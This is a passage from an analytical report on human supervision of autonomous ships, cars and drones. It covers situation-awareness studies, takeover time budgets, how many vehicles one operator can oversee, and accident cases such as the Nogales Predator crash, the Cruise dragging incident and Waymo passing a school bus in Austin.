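In each trial, the vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds, and then a sound signalled the hazard. Up to three other vehicles converged on it at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away. Participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They then rated their awareness with SART, on scales from 1 to 10, and their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The table shows the average ratings.

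| Vehicle | Interface | Overall awareness | Demand | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Cameras | 21.28 | 3.90 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest | 23.69 | 3.46 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 3.70 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Cameras | 15.98 | 5.76 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.52 | 4.67 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.26 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

Awareness was significantly lower and workload significantly higher for the drone than for the car. The drone had 14 possible hazard positions at three heights, compared with eight on one level for the car. People rated their overall awareness significantly higher with either version of the vest than with cameras alone, and their workload did not change significantly. Only the combination of vest and cameras significantly improved their understanding.

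People lost less understanding with the drone than the overall awareness score suggests. With cameras alone, the score was 5.3 points lower for the drone, mostly because people said the task was harder. Higher demand took away 5.6 points and poorer understanding 2.1, while greater attention added 2.4.

The results for the vest need similar caution. People with no picture rated their awareness higher than people with four cameras, which may reflect the limits of SART more than a real difference in awareness. The simulation gave the vest the hazards' positions, so the vest never missed one, whereas a real vest would miss any hazard the vehicle's software missed. Wang and colleagues based their analysis on the ratings, but whether people placed the hazards correctly would have been a better test.

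The experiment does not test long monitoring either. Its eighteen trials had ten quiet seconds each, a total of three minutes of uneventful watching, and a sound signaled when to pay attention. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer sessions and slower tasks still need to be studied.

### Distance or automation?

None of the studies described here separates the effect of remoteness from that of automation. Everyone in the Cranfield experiment watched an automated vehicle from outside, so they could not be compared with people steering or aboard a vehicle. The MUNIN trials also lacked these comparisons. Endsley and Kiris varied the automation, but not whether people were inside what they were directing.

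Laboratory participants usually sit at a screen, without a moving deck or engine noise. In this respect, they are more like a supervisor ashore than a pilot watching an autopilot, so the evidence that automation harms awareness may apply to remote operators better than its age and setting suggest. The nuclear operators also knew their plant mainly through instruments. It is not known how much direct physical cues, like those aboard a ship, would have protected either group's awareness.

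An experiment could test whether monitoring automation lowers awareness more ashore than aboard. Some people would work in a ship simulator with motion, sound and a full view, and others at the usual screens ashore. For several hours, half of each group would steer and half would watch an autopilot, and then the same fault would develop. If automation lowered awareness equally in both places, being aboard would offer no special protection. A larger drop ashore would mean that the motion, sound and view aboard help people stay aware while monitoring.

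## Taking over in time, with one machine or many

A supervisor who has lost track of a ship can often catch up in a few minutes. How much time they have depends on how fast the danger develops and how many other ships need attention. Zhang and Xu found in their review that shore operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when there is least time to catch up.

### The time budget

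The time to harm is how long a machine has before an accident if nobody acts. A remote operator can prevent the accident only if

detection + waiting + orientation + decision + link delay + manoeuvre ≤ time to harm

Detection lasts from the moment the danger arises until the software or the operator notices it. Waiting lasts until an operator is free. During orientation, the operator works out what is happening. After the decision, the command has to reach the machine, and the machine has to move clear of the danger. Link delay includes both the time the picture takes to reach the screen and the time the command takes to reach the machine.

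Suppose an autonomous ship and another ship are 2 nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 15 knots each. If neither turns, they will collide in four minutes. The collision rules require both to turn to starboard, but the other ship holds its course, so the autonomous ship has to avoid it alone. Now suppose a driverless car is doing 50 km/h towards an obstacle 100 metres ahead, which it will hit in 7.2 seconds. The times for the individual steps below are invented but plausible.

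| Step | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 s | 0.5 s |
| Waiting for an operator | 30 s | 0 s |
| Orientation | 60 s | 10 s |
| Decision | 15 s | 1 s |
| Link delay | 1 s | 0.3 s |
| Manoeuvre | 90 s | 1.2 s |
| **Total** | **211 s** | **13 s** |
| **Time to harm** | **240 s** | **7.2 s** |

The ship's operator succeeds with 29 seconds to spare. In the 90 seconds left for the manoeuvre, a ship that turns 30 degrees can move about 250 metres sideways, allowing 25 seconds for the turn to build up, which is enough to miss the other ship with little margin. If the operator is busy elsewhere for another minute, or the software detects the danger only when the ships are a mile apart, the turn comes too late.

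A safeguard has to work every time, and the car's operator doesn't meet that standard even when no other machine needs attention. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 16 metres, which the car would cover in 1.2 seconds without braking. After allowing for this and the other steps, the operator has 4.2 seconds to make sense of a street they may never have seen. Someone might sometimes manage that, but not reliably.

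The car therefore has to brake by itself. Once it has stopped, a remote assistant can help it get around the obstacle. A remote driver who is already steering has been watching the road and only needs to react, not take over.

### How long captains take to catch up

Orientation is the hardest step to estimate. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues looked for evidence on ordinary ships by asking 47 master mariners about calls for help from junior officers on watch. Until such a call, the ship more or less runs itself as far as the captain is concerned.

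In an emergency, the captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. For their most stressful call, the captains estimated that they took 3.1 minutes to arrive and catch up, and had 8.1 minutes available.

The margin is less comfortable than it looks from those averages, because nine captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest answer was ten. In five minutes, a container ship doing 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. Even the average captain would be too late for the two ships in the example, because three minutes of catching up would leave one minute for a manoeuvre that takes a minute and a half.

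A remote operator would probably already be at the console and wouldn't have to walk to the bridge. But the captains also had an officer to brief them. In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while 18 of 37 rated the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment as effective. A supervisor ashore would have to rely on the equipment, at least at first. All these figures come from the captains' recollections, and they may not remember accurately how long an emergency lasted.

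### The Trondheim ferry experiment

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put takeovers to a more direct test at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Thirty-two people supervised simulated ferries. Half were licensed navigators and half regular video-game players, which made little difference to the results. The researchers varied four other things:

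- the number of vessels (one or three)
- the time spent watching before anything went wrong (5 or 30 minutes)
- the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds)
- whether the operator had a decision support system.

Each participant dealt with two incidents. In the first, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the event and take over. People performed worse when they oversaw three vessels, had only 20 seconds or had no decision support. Those who watched for longer were more bored, but this had only minor effects on their performance.

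Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) analysed a collision scenario from the experiment in detail in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. The ferry was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. It stops by itself to let a boat pass, but in this scenario stopping for one boat put it in the path of another, and it could not handle both. The second boat was approaching at about 5 knots, so it was roughly 50 metres away when participants had 20 seconds to take over and 150 metres away when they had 60. Some participants received an on-screen warning to take over. The table shows how many took control before the collision would have happened.

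| Time available | Ferries supervised | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One or three | 100% | 100% |

With a minute available, everyone took over in time, even with three ferries and no warning, but nobody managed this in 20 seconds. A warning helped most when people had little time and several ferries to check, probably because it shortens detection and shows them which ferry to look at.

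Participants who took over in time did not always take over well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still further away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover was 69 per cent with 60 seconds and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. Three participants collided even though they had taken over beforehand. After pressing the button, an operator still needs enough time to carry out the manoeuvre.

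The percentages come from very small groups. Dividing 32 people equally among the eight combinations would have put four in each, and four failures out of four are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 60 per cent. The groups were probably unequal, because the paper reports ten collisions before takeover and equal groups would have produced only six. The people with three ferries also had heavier traffic to watch, with fifteen boats instead of fewer than ten, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries.

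The experiment was also easier than real supervision, because the researchers required participants to keep watching the screens, and volunteers in a simulator expect something to go wrong, though a professional would have more practice with the equipment. The safest conclusion is that if people who are already watching can't reliably take over within 20 seconds, designers should not expect it of someone who has to be called.

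### Porathe's quick-orientation display

Porathe asks whether a handover to a remote operator should allow "six seconds or six minutes", and answers that it depends on the situation and on what the operator has been doing. Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels", which would indicate how quickly the operator can respond, so that the ship's software can request help early enough. An operator watching one ship enter a harbour might have to respond within seconds, while one looking after several ships in open water might have minutes.

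Porathe's other proposal is meant to help operators orient themselves faster. In *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (2022), he sketches a "quickly getting into the loop display", which opens on the operator's screen when the ship's software needs help. It always has the same layout, so that operators can learn where to look.

In his example, another ship is approaching from the port side and should give way but has not. The display has an orange border, meaning a warning, while yellow would mean information and red an alarm. An icon in the top left corner shows the other ship's type and size, and the angle from which a person on the bridge would see it. Another symbol combines the wind, the current and the visibility. Visibility matters because different collision rules apply in fog. The text gives the problem, the rule that applies and the action the software is about to take. A chart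 or camera view shows the situation, and a countdown shows that the software will act in 36 seconds.

The operator can tell the ship to act immediately, choose a different action, or let the countdown run out, in which case the ship carries out its own plan. Porathe insists that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. An operator who exceeds the time budget therefore loses the chance to improve on the software's plan, but the ship still has a plan to follow.

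Porathe uses the cruise ship Viking Sky to show why the operator should be able to override that plan. In March 2019, the ship's engines shut down automatically because of low oil pressure during a storm off the Norwegian coast, with 1,373 people aboard. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted an engine. Shutting down protects an engine from damage, but here it put the ship at risk when sheltered water was only about half an hour away. Porathe would have given the crew a button to defer the shutdown.

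Nobody seems to have tested the display. Porathe proposed it in 2021 without consulting any users, wrote in 2022 that future studies would test it, and still presented it as a sketch in 2023. He also recognises, as its main limitation, that the display never opens if the software misses a problem, and that the operator loses time reading about the wrong problem if the software misidentifies it.

The countdown needs testing most. Porathe meant the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead. If it first opened with 36 seconds left, the operator would have to read an icon, a weather symbol, three pieces of text and a chart in that time, whereas the ferry participants had a minute, which was enough. Operators this rushed may accept the software's plan without checking it. An experiment could test this by making the plan wrong in some trials and counting how often operators with and without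 the display notice the error.

### How many machines can one person handle?

In 2003, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich published a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage, which they called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working well again, including the time to switch attention to it and understand its situation. The formula is

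fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others. If each robot needs five minutes of attention and then runs for 20 minutes, the person can help four others before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is five.

The formula assumes that the person always turns to each robot exactly when it needs attention. Mary Cummings and her colleagues pointed out that machines often have to wait, and added a waiting time (WT):

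fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs anything. The second kind of waiting is easy to overlook because no queue appears on screen. In 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell reported that including waiting cut their estimates of how many simulated drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and that lost awareness was the main cause. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only had to handle exceptions, waiting caused by lost awareness cut the estimate by 36 per cent.

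### MUNIN's six ships

The MUNIN project planned for each operator to supervise about six ships in open water and fewer in busy waters. Porathe, who helped design the control centre, explains that the number came from a routine the project called active monitoring. Operators would spend ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its main readings, and return to it once an hour.

Each ship gets ten minutes of attention and runs alone for 50, so the fan-out formula without waiting gives 50/10 + 1 = 6. Now suppose a ship that needs attention waits an average of two minutes because the operator is busy with another ship and eight minutes because the operator hasn't noticed. The fan-out is then 50/20 + 1 = 3.5, so one person can handle only three ships.

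The waiting times are invented, but six ships at ten minutes each fill the hour, so any delay pushes back every later visit. Porathe jokes that he would now say five ships, with ten minutes left for coffee. The number of ships per operator matters for the cost of such a centre. In the MUNIN concept, 18 operators, six in each of three rooms, would supervise about 100 ships. With three ships per operator, the centre would need 34 operators on duty.

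The ten minutes were part of a plan for keeping operators in the loop, not a measurement of how long it takes to understand a ship, so the agreement with the formula does not confirm the number. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden University, notes the lack of research on how many autonomous vessels one person can monitor. Its own 13 participants, split between one, three and six vessels, were too few to settle the question. Some plans are more ambitious than MUNIN's, and *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships* mentions an aim of ten ships per operator.

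Fan-out also doesn't measure whether the operator will respond to a particular emergency in time. If an operator spends half of each hour on work that can't be interrupted, half of all alarms will arrive during that work. An operator could manage six ships well on average and still miss the four minutes when one of them needed help.

### Waymo's 43 cars

According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Waymo said in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. That is one assistant for every 43 cars. Each assistant probably covers fewer cars on the road, because some will be parked or charging.

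MUNIN's operators would have monitored their ships continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so the ratios don't show that one assistant does the work of seven ship supervisors. The basic fan-out formula gives a ratio of 43 if a request takes 30 seconds to answer and a car can drive for 21 minutes between requests. Nobody outside the company can check whether Waymo's cars go that long between requests, because none of the companies that answered the senator disclosed how often their assistants intervene.

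Cars will usually wait less if the assistants share all the requests than if each assistant has 43 cars of their own. A car with its own assistant has to wait whenever that person is busy, even if the other 69 are free. But an assistant who takes requests from any of 3,000 cars will usually know nothing about the car that sends one, and will need longer to understand its situation. A supervisor who checked on a ship 20 minutes ago already has some idea of what it was doing. Sharing requests therefore makes sense for a stopped car with a simple question, but would make less sense for a ship in a complicated channel.

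Sharing also works well because requests from different cars are usually unrelated. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 assistants will be busy. If the requests are independent, the number will hardly ever exceed 40, so 70 assistants are plenty.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some of them blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

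Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

The cars were driving about as well as before, but they had all met the same problem at the same time, so their requests were no longer independent. The average number of requests per hour was therefore no use for estimating how many assistants they would need.

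As a rough calculation, suppose 800 cars are in the affected area. Each drives for two minutes before it reaches another dead light, and each asks for confirmation every time. If all 70 assistants drop their other work and each takes 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. The cars would need 320 answers a minute to avoid a queue. Each car therefore waits more than three minutes at every junction, and at any moment about 450 cars are stopped in the street waiting for an assistant.

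These figures probably overstate the problem, because Waymo's cars requested help only occasionally. But they also leave out the extra time an assistant may need to understand a junction full of stopped cars, and when answers take longer, more cars stop.

Doubling the number of assistants would reduce the average wait in this example to about 20 seconds, but the company would be paying 70 extra people who were needed only during power cuts. Reducing the number of questions is much cheaper. If the cars asked at only one dead light in ten, the original 70 assistants could answer them without a lasting queue. Waymo chose this kind of remedy, saying it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively. This removes a human check, which is reasonable only if the cars can judge these junctions well enough without it.

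One person could also answer the same question for many cars at once, by confirming that the power is out across a district and that every car there should treat dead lights as four-way stops. The assistants could then concentrate on cars with an additional difficulty, such as a police officer directing traffic. But a wrong answer would also reach every car at once, so that person would need better information than one car's cameras can provide, such as a report from the electricity company.

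Ships can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If each of an operator's six ships needs five minutes of urgent help once in every 100 hours, at random, the chance that one ship's emergency overlaps with another's is less than 1 per cent. If all six are in the same storm, the chance is much higher. A remote operations centre could reduce this risk by giving each operator ships in different waters, so that several operators would each get one or two urgent calls in a storm, instead of one operator getting six. The operators would then have to keep several kinds of weather and traffic in mind, so they might take longer to orient themselves. Spreading the ships out also would not reduce the risk from a fault in software that all the ships share.

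## Accidents in which remote operators had a wrong or late picture

Simulator studies show which mistakes remote operators are likely to make, and accident investigations document those they have made with real aircraft and cars. Some investigations also let us compare what was on the operator's screen with what was happening around the vehicle.

### The fuel lever near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings the following year.

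The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Either console could do either job, so the same lever adjusted the iris on the camera console and controlled the fuel on the flying console. Its middle position held the iris setting on the camera console but shut the engine down on the flying console.

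When the pilot's console froze, he switched control of the aircraft to a second console without using the checklist, which required him to match the levers on the two consoles first. The second console's lever was in the fuel cutoff position, so the engine stopped as soon as that console took over.

The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link routine, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course until contact returned. That was a reasonable response to a faulty console, but the aircraft couldn't climb because its engine wasn't running. It glided down until the ground station could no longer reach it by radio. It had also switched off its satellite link to save its battery.

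The NTSB listed the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. The pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours. The NTSB also blamed the manufacturer's maintenance and the operator's weak supervision of the programme. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice before takeoff on the day of the flight.

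Distance helps explain why the pilot failed to recover after cutting the fuel. It does not explain why he cut it, since a pilot aboard could also skip a checklist and leave a lever in the wrong place. But in a single-engine aircraft, anyone aboard would have heard the engine stop and probably looked at the fuel lever within seconds. The pilot on the ground had to diagnose the failure from his displays. The NTSB recommended that the manufacturer provide clearer visual and audible warnings of critical faults such as a stopped engine, ranked by urgency.

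### The convoy in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, fired on three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians, including women and children. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, put the death toll at up to 23.

A Predator crew in Nevada watched a convoy for three and a half hours. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same feed and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew combined these messages with their own observations and reported by radio to a special forces unit in Afghanistan, whose commander had to decide whether the convoy was about to attack his troops.

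The video showed people, vehicles and indistinct objects that might have been weapons. The crew expected to see fighters and interpreted much of what they saw that way, including the travellers' stop to pray. When the screeners reported seeing a child, crew members doubted it. The crew later told the ground unit about two possible children but, when asked their ages, described them as adolescents. McHale found that the crew had ignored or played down information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force.

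The screeners noticed signs of children in the video, but their warning lost force as people passed it on. An observation went from screener to crew, from crew to the ground unit's radio controller, and from the controller to the commander. If each person passes on a doubt 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the commander only about half the time. Image quality also contributed, since a clearer picture might have shown the women. The evidence does not support delay as an explanation, because a lag of a second or two hardly matters in three and a half hours of watching.

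McHale also blamed command posts that failed to give the commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. The commander therefore had a worse picture than the organisation as a whole. This is close to Salmon's view that systems lose awareness, though it still matters who had the information and did not pass it on.

Dekker and van Winsen's warning about hindsight applies less here than in many accidents, because the chat messages and radio recordings show that the people involved had reasons for doubt before anyone knew the outcome. The helicopter crews, who could see the vehicles for themselves, did not correct the mistake at first either. They had arrived expecting a hostile convoy, and they stopped firing only when they noticed women among the survivors.

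### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

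The fullest public account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both, so this is not an independent official report, but it is detailed and often unflattering to the company. Exponent found that the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. One side camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

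Remote staff could hardly have prevented the dragging, because the car started moving again by itself and covered the 20 feet in a few seconds. In the minutes after the crash, they received a low-resolution clip about three seconds long and a 14-second clip that showed the collision but not the dragging. Early the next morning, Cruise employees obtained a longer video that showed the dragging. By then, contractors at the scene had photographed blood and skin on the road, which suggested the car had moved after the impact.

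The remote staff's picture was late and incomplete, but the automation caused the second injury before they could act. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond to a collision.

Regulators then had the same problem. In meetings the next day, Cruise's staff played the longer video without saying that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that they had meant the video to show this, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

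A Waymo car responded more safely after it hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child had run out from between stopped vehicles, and the car stopped almost immediately after the collision. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries and had already walked to the side of the road. No remote assistant could have braked in time here either, but the car stayed where it was until a person was involved.

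### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, hinged signs on the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video, an empty Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The stationary Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

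The Waymo moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it, making six in all. Nobody was hurt.

The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer or describe what the assistant could see, but its details make some explanations less likely.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second could not explain the wrong answer. The picture would have had to date from before the bus switched on its signals, and by the time the assistant answered, the Waymo had stopped and four other vehicles had driven past. Weaker evidence against a delay is that the car was standing still and the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's usual delay is shorter than it is for its staff in the Philippines. A frozen picture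 could explain the answer, but nobody has published evidence of one.

The senator's office also asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence. Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local licence, but this one worked in Michigan and very probably had a US licence. Either way, the car's query was about what was visible on the street, so answering it did not require knowledge of Texas traffic law.

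The remote assistant may have had a poor view of the bus. It was in the far lane on the other side of the road, with a turning lane and another traffic lane between it and the Waymo. Three vehicles used that traffic lane after the Waymo stopped, and each could have briefly blocked the cameras' view. The fourth vehicle passed on the Waymo's other side, so it could not have blocked the view.

Flashing lights are also easy to miss in a still image or a jerky video. If a light is on for a tenth of the time, a single randomly timed image has a 10 per cent chance of showing it lit, and ten such images have a 65 per cent chance of showing it lit at least once. But the stop arms stayed out, so an assistant with a clear view could have seen them even if the lights were missed. Colour blindness is also an unlikely explanation, because Waymo tests for it, according to the company's *Advice, not control*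 (2026).

The wording of the question may have contributed. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean either another kind of vehicle or a school bus with its signals off. The NTSB does not say whether the assistant could answer "unsure" or ask for another view. If the only choices were yes and no, someone who could not see the signals might have chosen "No" because they had not seen any.

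The assistant may also have inferred from the traffic that the bus's signals were off, since four vehicles had passed it without stopping. Or the assistant may have been hurrying and relied on whatever stood out first, or have meant to answer "Yes" and pressed the wrong button. Waymo told the senator that these exchanges typically last only seconds before the assistant becomes available to another car.

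On the present evidence, overseas delay is the weakest of these explanations. A bad view, a badly designed question and a human slip are all still plausible. The recorded images and the assistant's screen, with the time each picture arrived, would make it much easier to tell them apart.

Having a driver on the spot would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, since five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB describes all five as passenger vehicles, and they presumably had people at the wheel. Those drivers had a direct view of the bus and were better placed to see the stop arm, but some may have missed the signals, and others may have seen them and broken the law.

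### Rejecting bad advice

Waymo published *Advice, not control* on 17 February, five weeks after the incident and two weeks before the NTSB's preliminary report. It says that Waymo's driving system can use or reject an assistant's advice. The other companies gave the senator similar assurances. Aurora wrote that its trucks would not accept a recommendation when that would be unsafe, and Nuro wrote that its system is designed to override inputs that could create a risk.

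The Austin case, which the senator's office cites against these assurances, casts more doubt on some than on others. As an example of a car exercising its own judgement, Waymo describes one that waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The car can do this check alone because it has detected the cyclist and can predict a collision. Motional similarly told the senator that its cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path.

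In Austin, the lane ahead of the Waymo may well have been clear. Proceeding was wrong because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was the subject of the car's query. A check for obstacles would not catch a wrong answer to such a query. The companies' assurance may therefore be true of advice about where to drive, yet offer little protection against false information about what something is.

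A car could protect itself by treating the answer as evidence and combining it with its own estimate. Suppose that its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16 per cent. That is far too high for driving past children who may be crossing the road. If a second assistant also says "No", and makes mistakes independently of the first, the probability falls to about 0.4 per cent. Two assistants looking at the same blocked view would not be independent, so the second answer would then add much less.

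These figures are invented, and nobody outside Waymo knows how its software weighs an answer. But a wrong "No" was much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes" would have been, because it sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children instead of keeping the car waiting until the bus left. A system that gives both answers equal weight makes poor use of its ability to reject advice.

The remote assistant's answer may also have made less difference than it seems. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies, and its software had a record of moving off too early. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Koopman, quotes Waymo's December 2025 recall notice, which explains that a car that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again to clear the path if its software determined that it was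 blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

Koopman does not think this explains the videos from Austin. Many show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed down, and a stopped bus with its door open is not about to move. His objection suggests more than one fault. On 12 January, the Waymo did stop, and it moved after the assistant answered. The answer is the obvious reason it moved, but only the car's records can show whether it would have stayed stopped without an answer.

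### What investigators have found since

The Austin incident was one of many. In November 2025, Topka, a regulator at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), noted in an email to Waymo that the school district had documented 19 cases of the company's cars illegally passing its buses (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). She asked whether Waymo had stopped operating while children travel to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, which put the number of violations at two dozen or more by January.

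The NTSB later added a case from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). No published information about that case indicates whether a remote assistant was involved.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the later incidents, which should include the one on 12 January. If wrong answers from assistants caused several of them, fixing the driving software alone would not have been enough.

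The NTSB had not announced a probable cause for the January incident by mid-November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January.

### Tesla's collisions under remote control

Waymo says its assistants have never driven a car remotely on the road, but Tesla's operators have. Tesla told the senator that remote driving is a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software checks the connection quality before accepting commands. The purpose is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive in person.

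A Tesla Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston when a remote operator took over, steered it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour, according to a crash report Tesla filed with NHTSA (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). It was the first time Tesla had entered "remote" as the driver type in such a report, though two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, also happened during remote interventions.

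Walford doesn't say what the operator could see. At that speed a car moves only about 45 centimetres in half a second, so delay is probably not the main explanation. Missing cues seem more relevant, since the operator could not feel the car tilt or the tyres leave the road. Grass can also hide a stump, and a stump close to the bumper may be below the cameras' view. Any of these would be consistent with the collision, but a driver in the car might have missed the stump too.

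The speed limit helps protect people inside the car, since a collision at walking pace is unlikely to hurt them, but it would offer less protection to a small child in front of the car. The operators take over only in places the software could not handle, so they face harder manoeuvres than an average driver, with a worse view.

### What the cases have in common

All of these operators had some information. The Nogales pilot had an altitude reading, the Uruzgan crew had hours of video, and Cruise's staff had a clip of the collision. But they lacked or misread one decisive fact, such as the position of the fuel valve or the presence of a woman under the car. More data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped.

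Transmission delay does not explain any of the accidents well. The Cruise staff's picture was hours late, but mostly because the first clips ended too soon. Delay would do the most damage when operators steer cars remotely in traffic, which most companies avoid, so these accidents do not show that delay is harmless.

In several cases, uncertainty was also lost as information passed from one person or machine to another. Possible children reported by the screeners were later described as adolescents, and the Cruise software classified an uncertain impact as a side collision. In Austin, the assistant's judgment about the bus reached the car as a single word, which did not indicate whether the assistant was confident or guessing.

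Two of the accidents became worse because the machine carried out a routine meant to make it safe. The Predator's lost-link routine was safe only if the engine was running, and the Cruise car's pullover was safe only if nobody was underneath. The Nogales pilot triggered the lost-link routine deliberately because he did not know that the engine had stopped.

### The interventions nobody counts

Accident reports give a distorted sample of remote operation. Investigators don't hear about it when a remote assistant correctly identifies a school bus and the car waits. They also don't normally hear about a wrong answer if there was no bus camera or witness nearby. Koopman points out that most of the known violations come from Austin because its school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles.

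The sample can also make poor information look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that remote operators lack an important fact in 90 per cent of all sessions, and that this has no effect on the risk of an accident. Investigators would still find such a gap in nine out of ten accidents. To learn whether these gaps cause accidents, they would have to check how often the gaps occur in similar sessions that ended well.

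The companies keep many of the records needed for that comparison. May Mobility told the senator it records its assistants' screens during their shifts, and Aurora said it starts recording as soon as an assistant opens the software. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. But all seven companies declined to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene.

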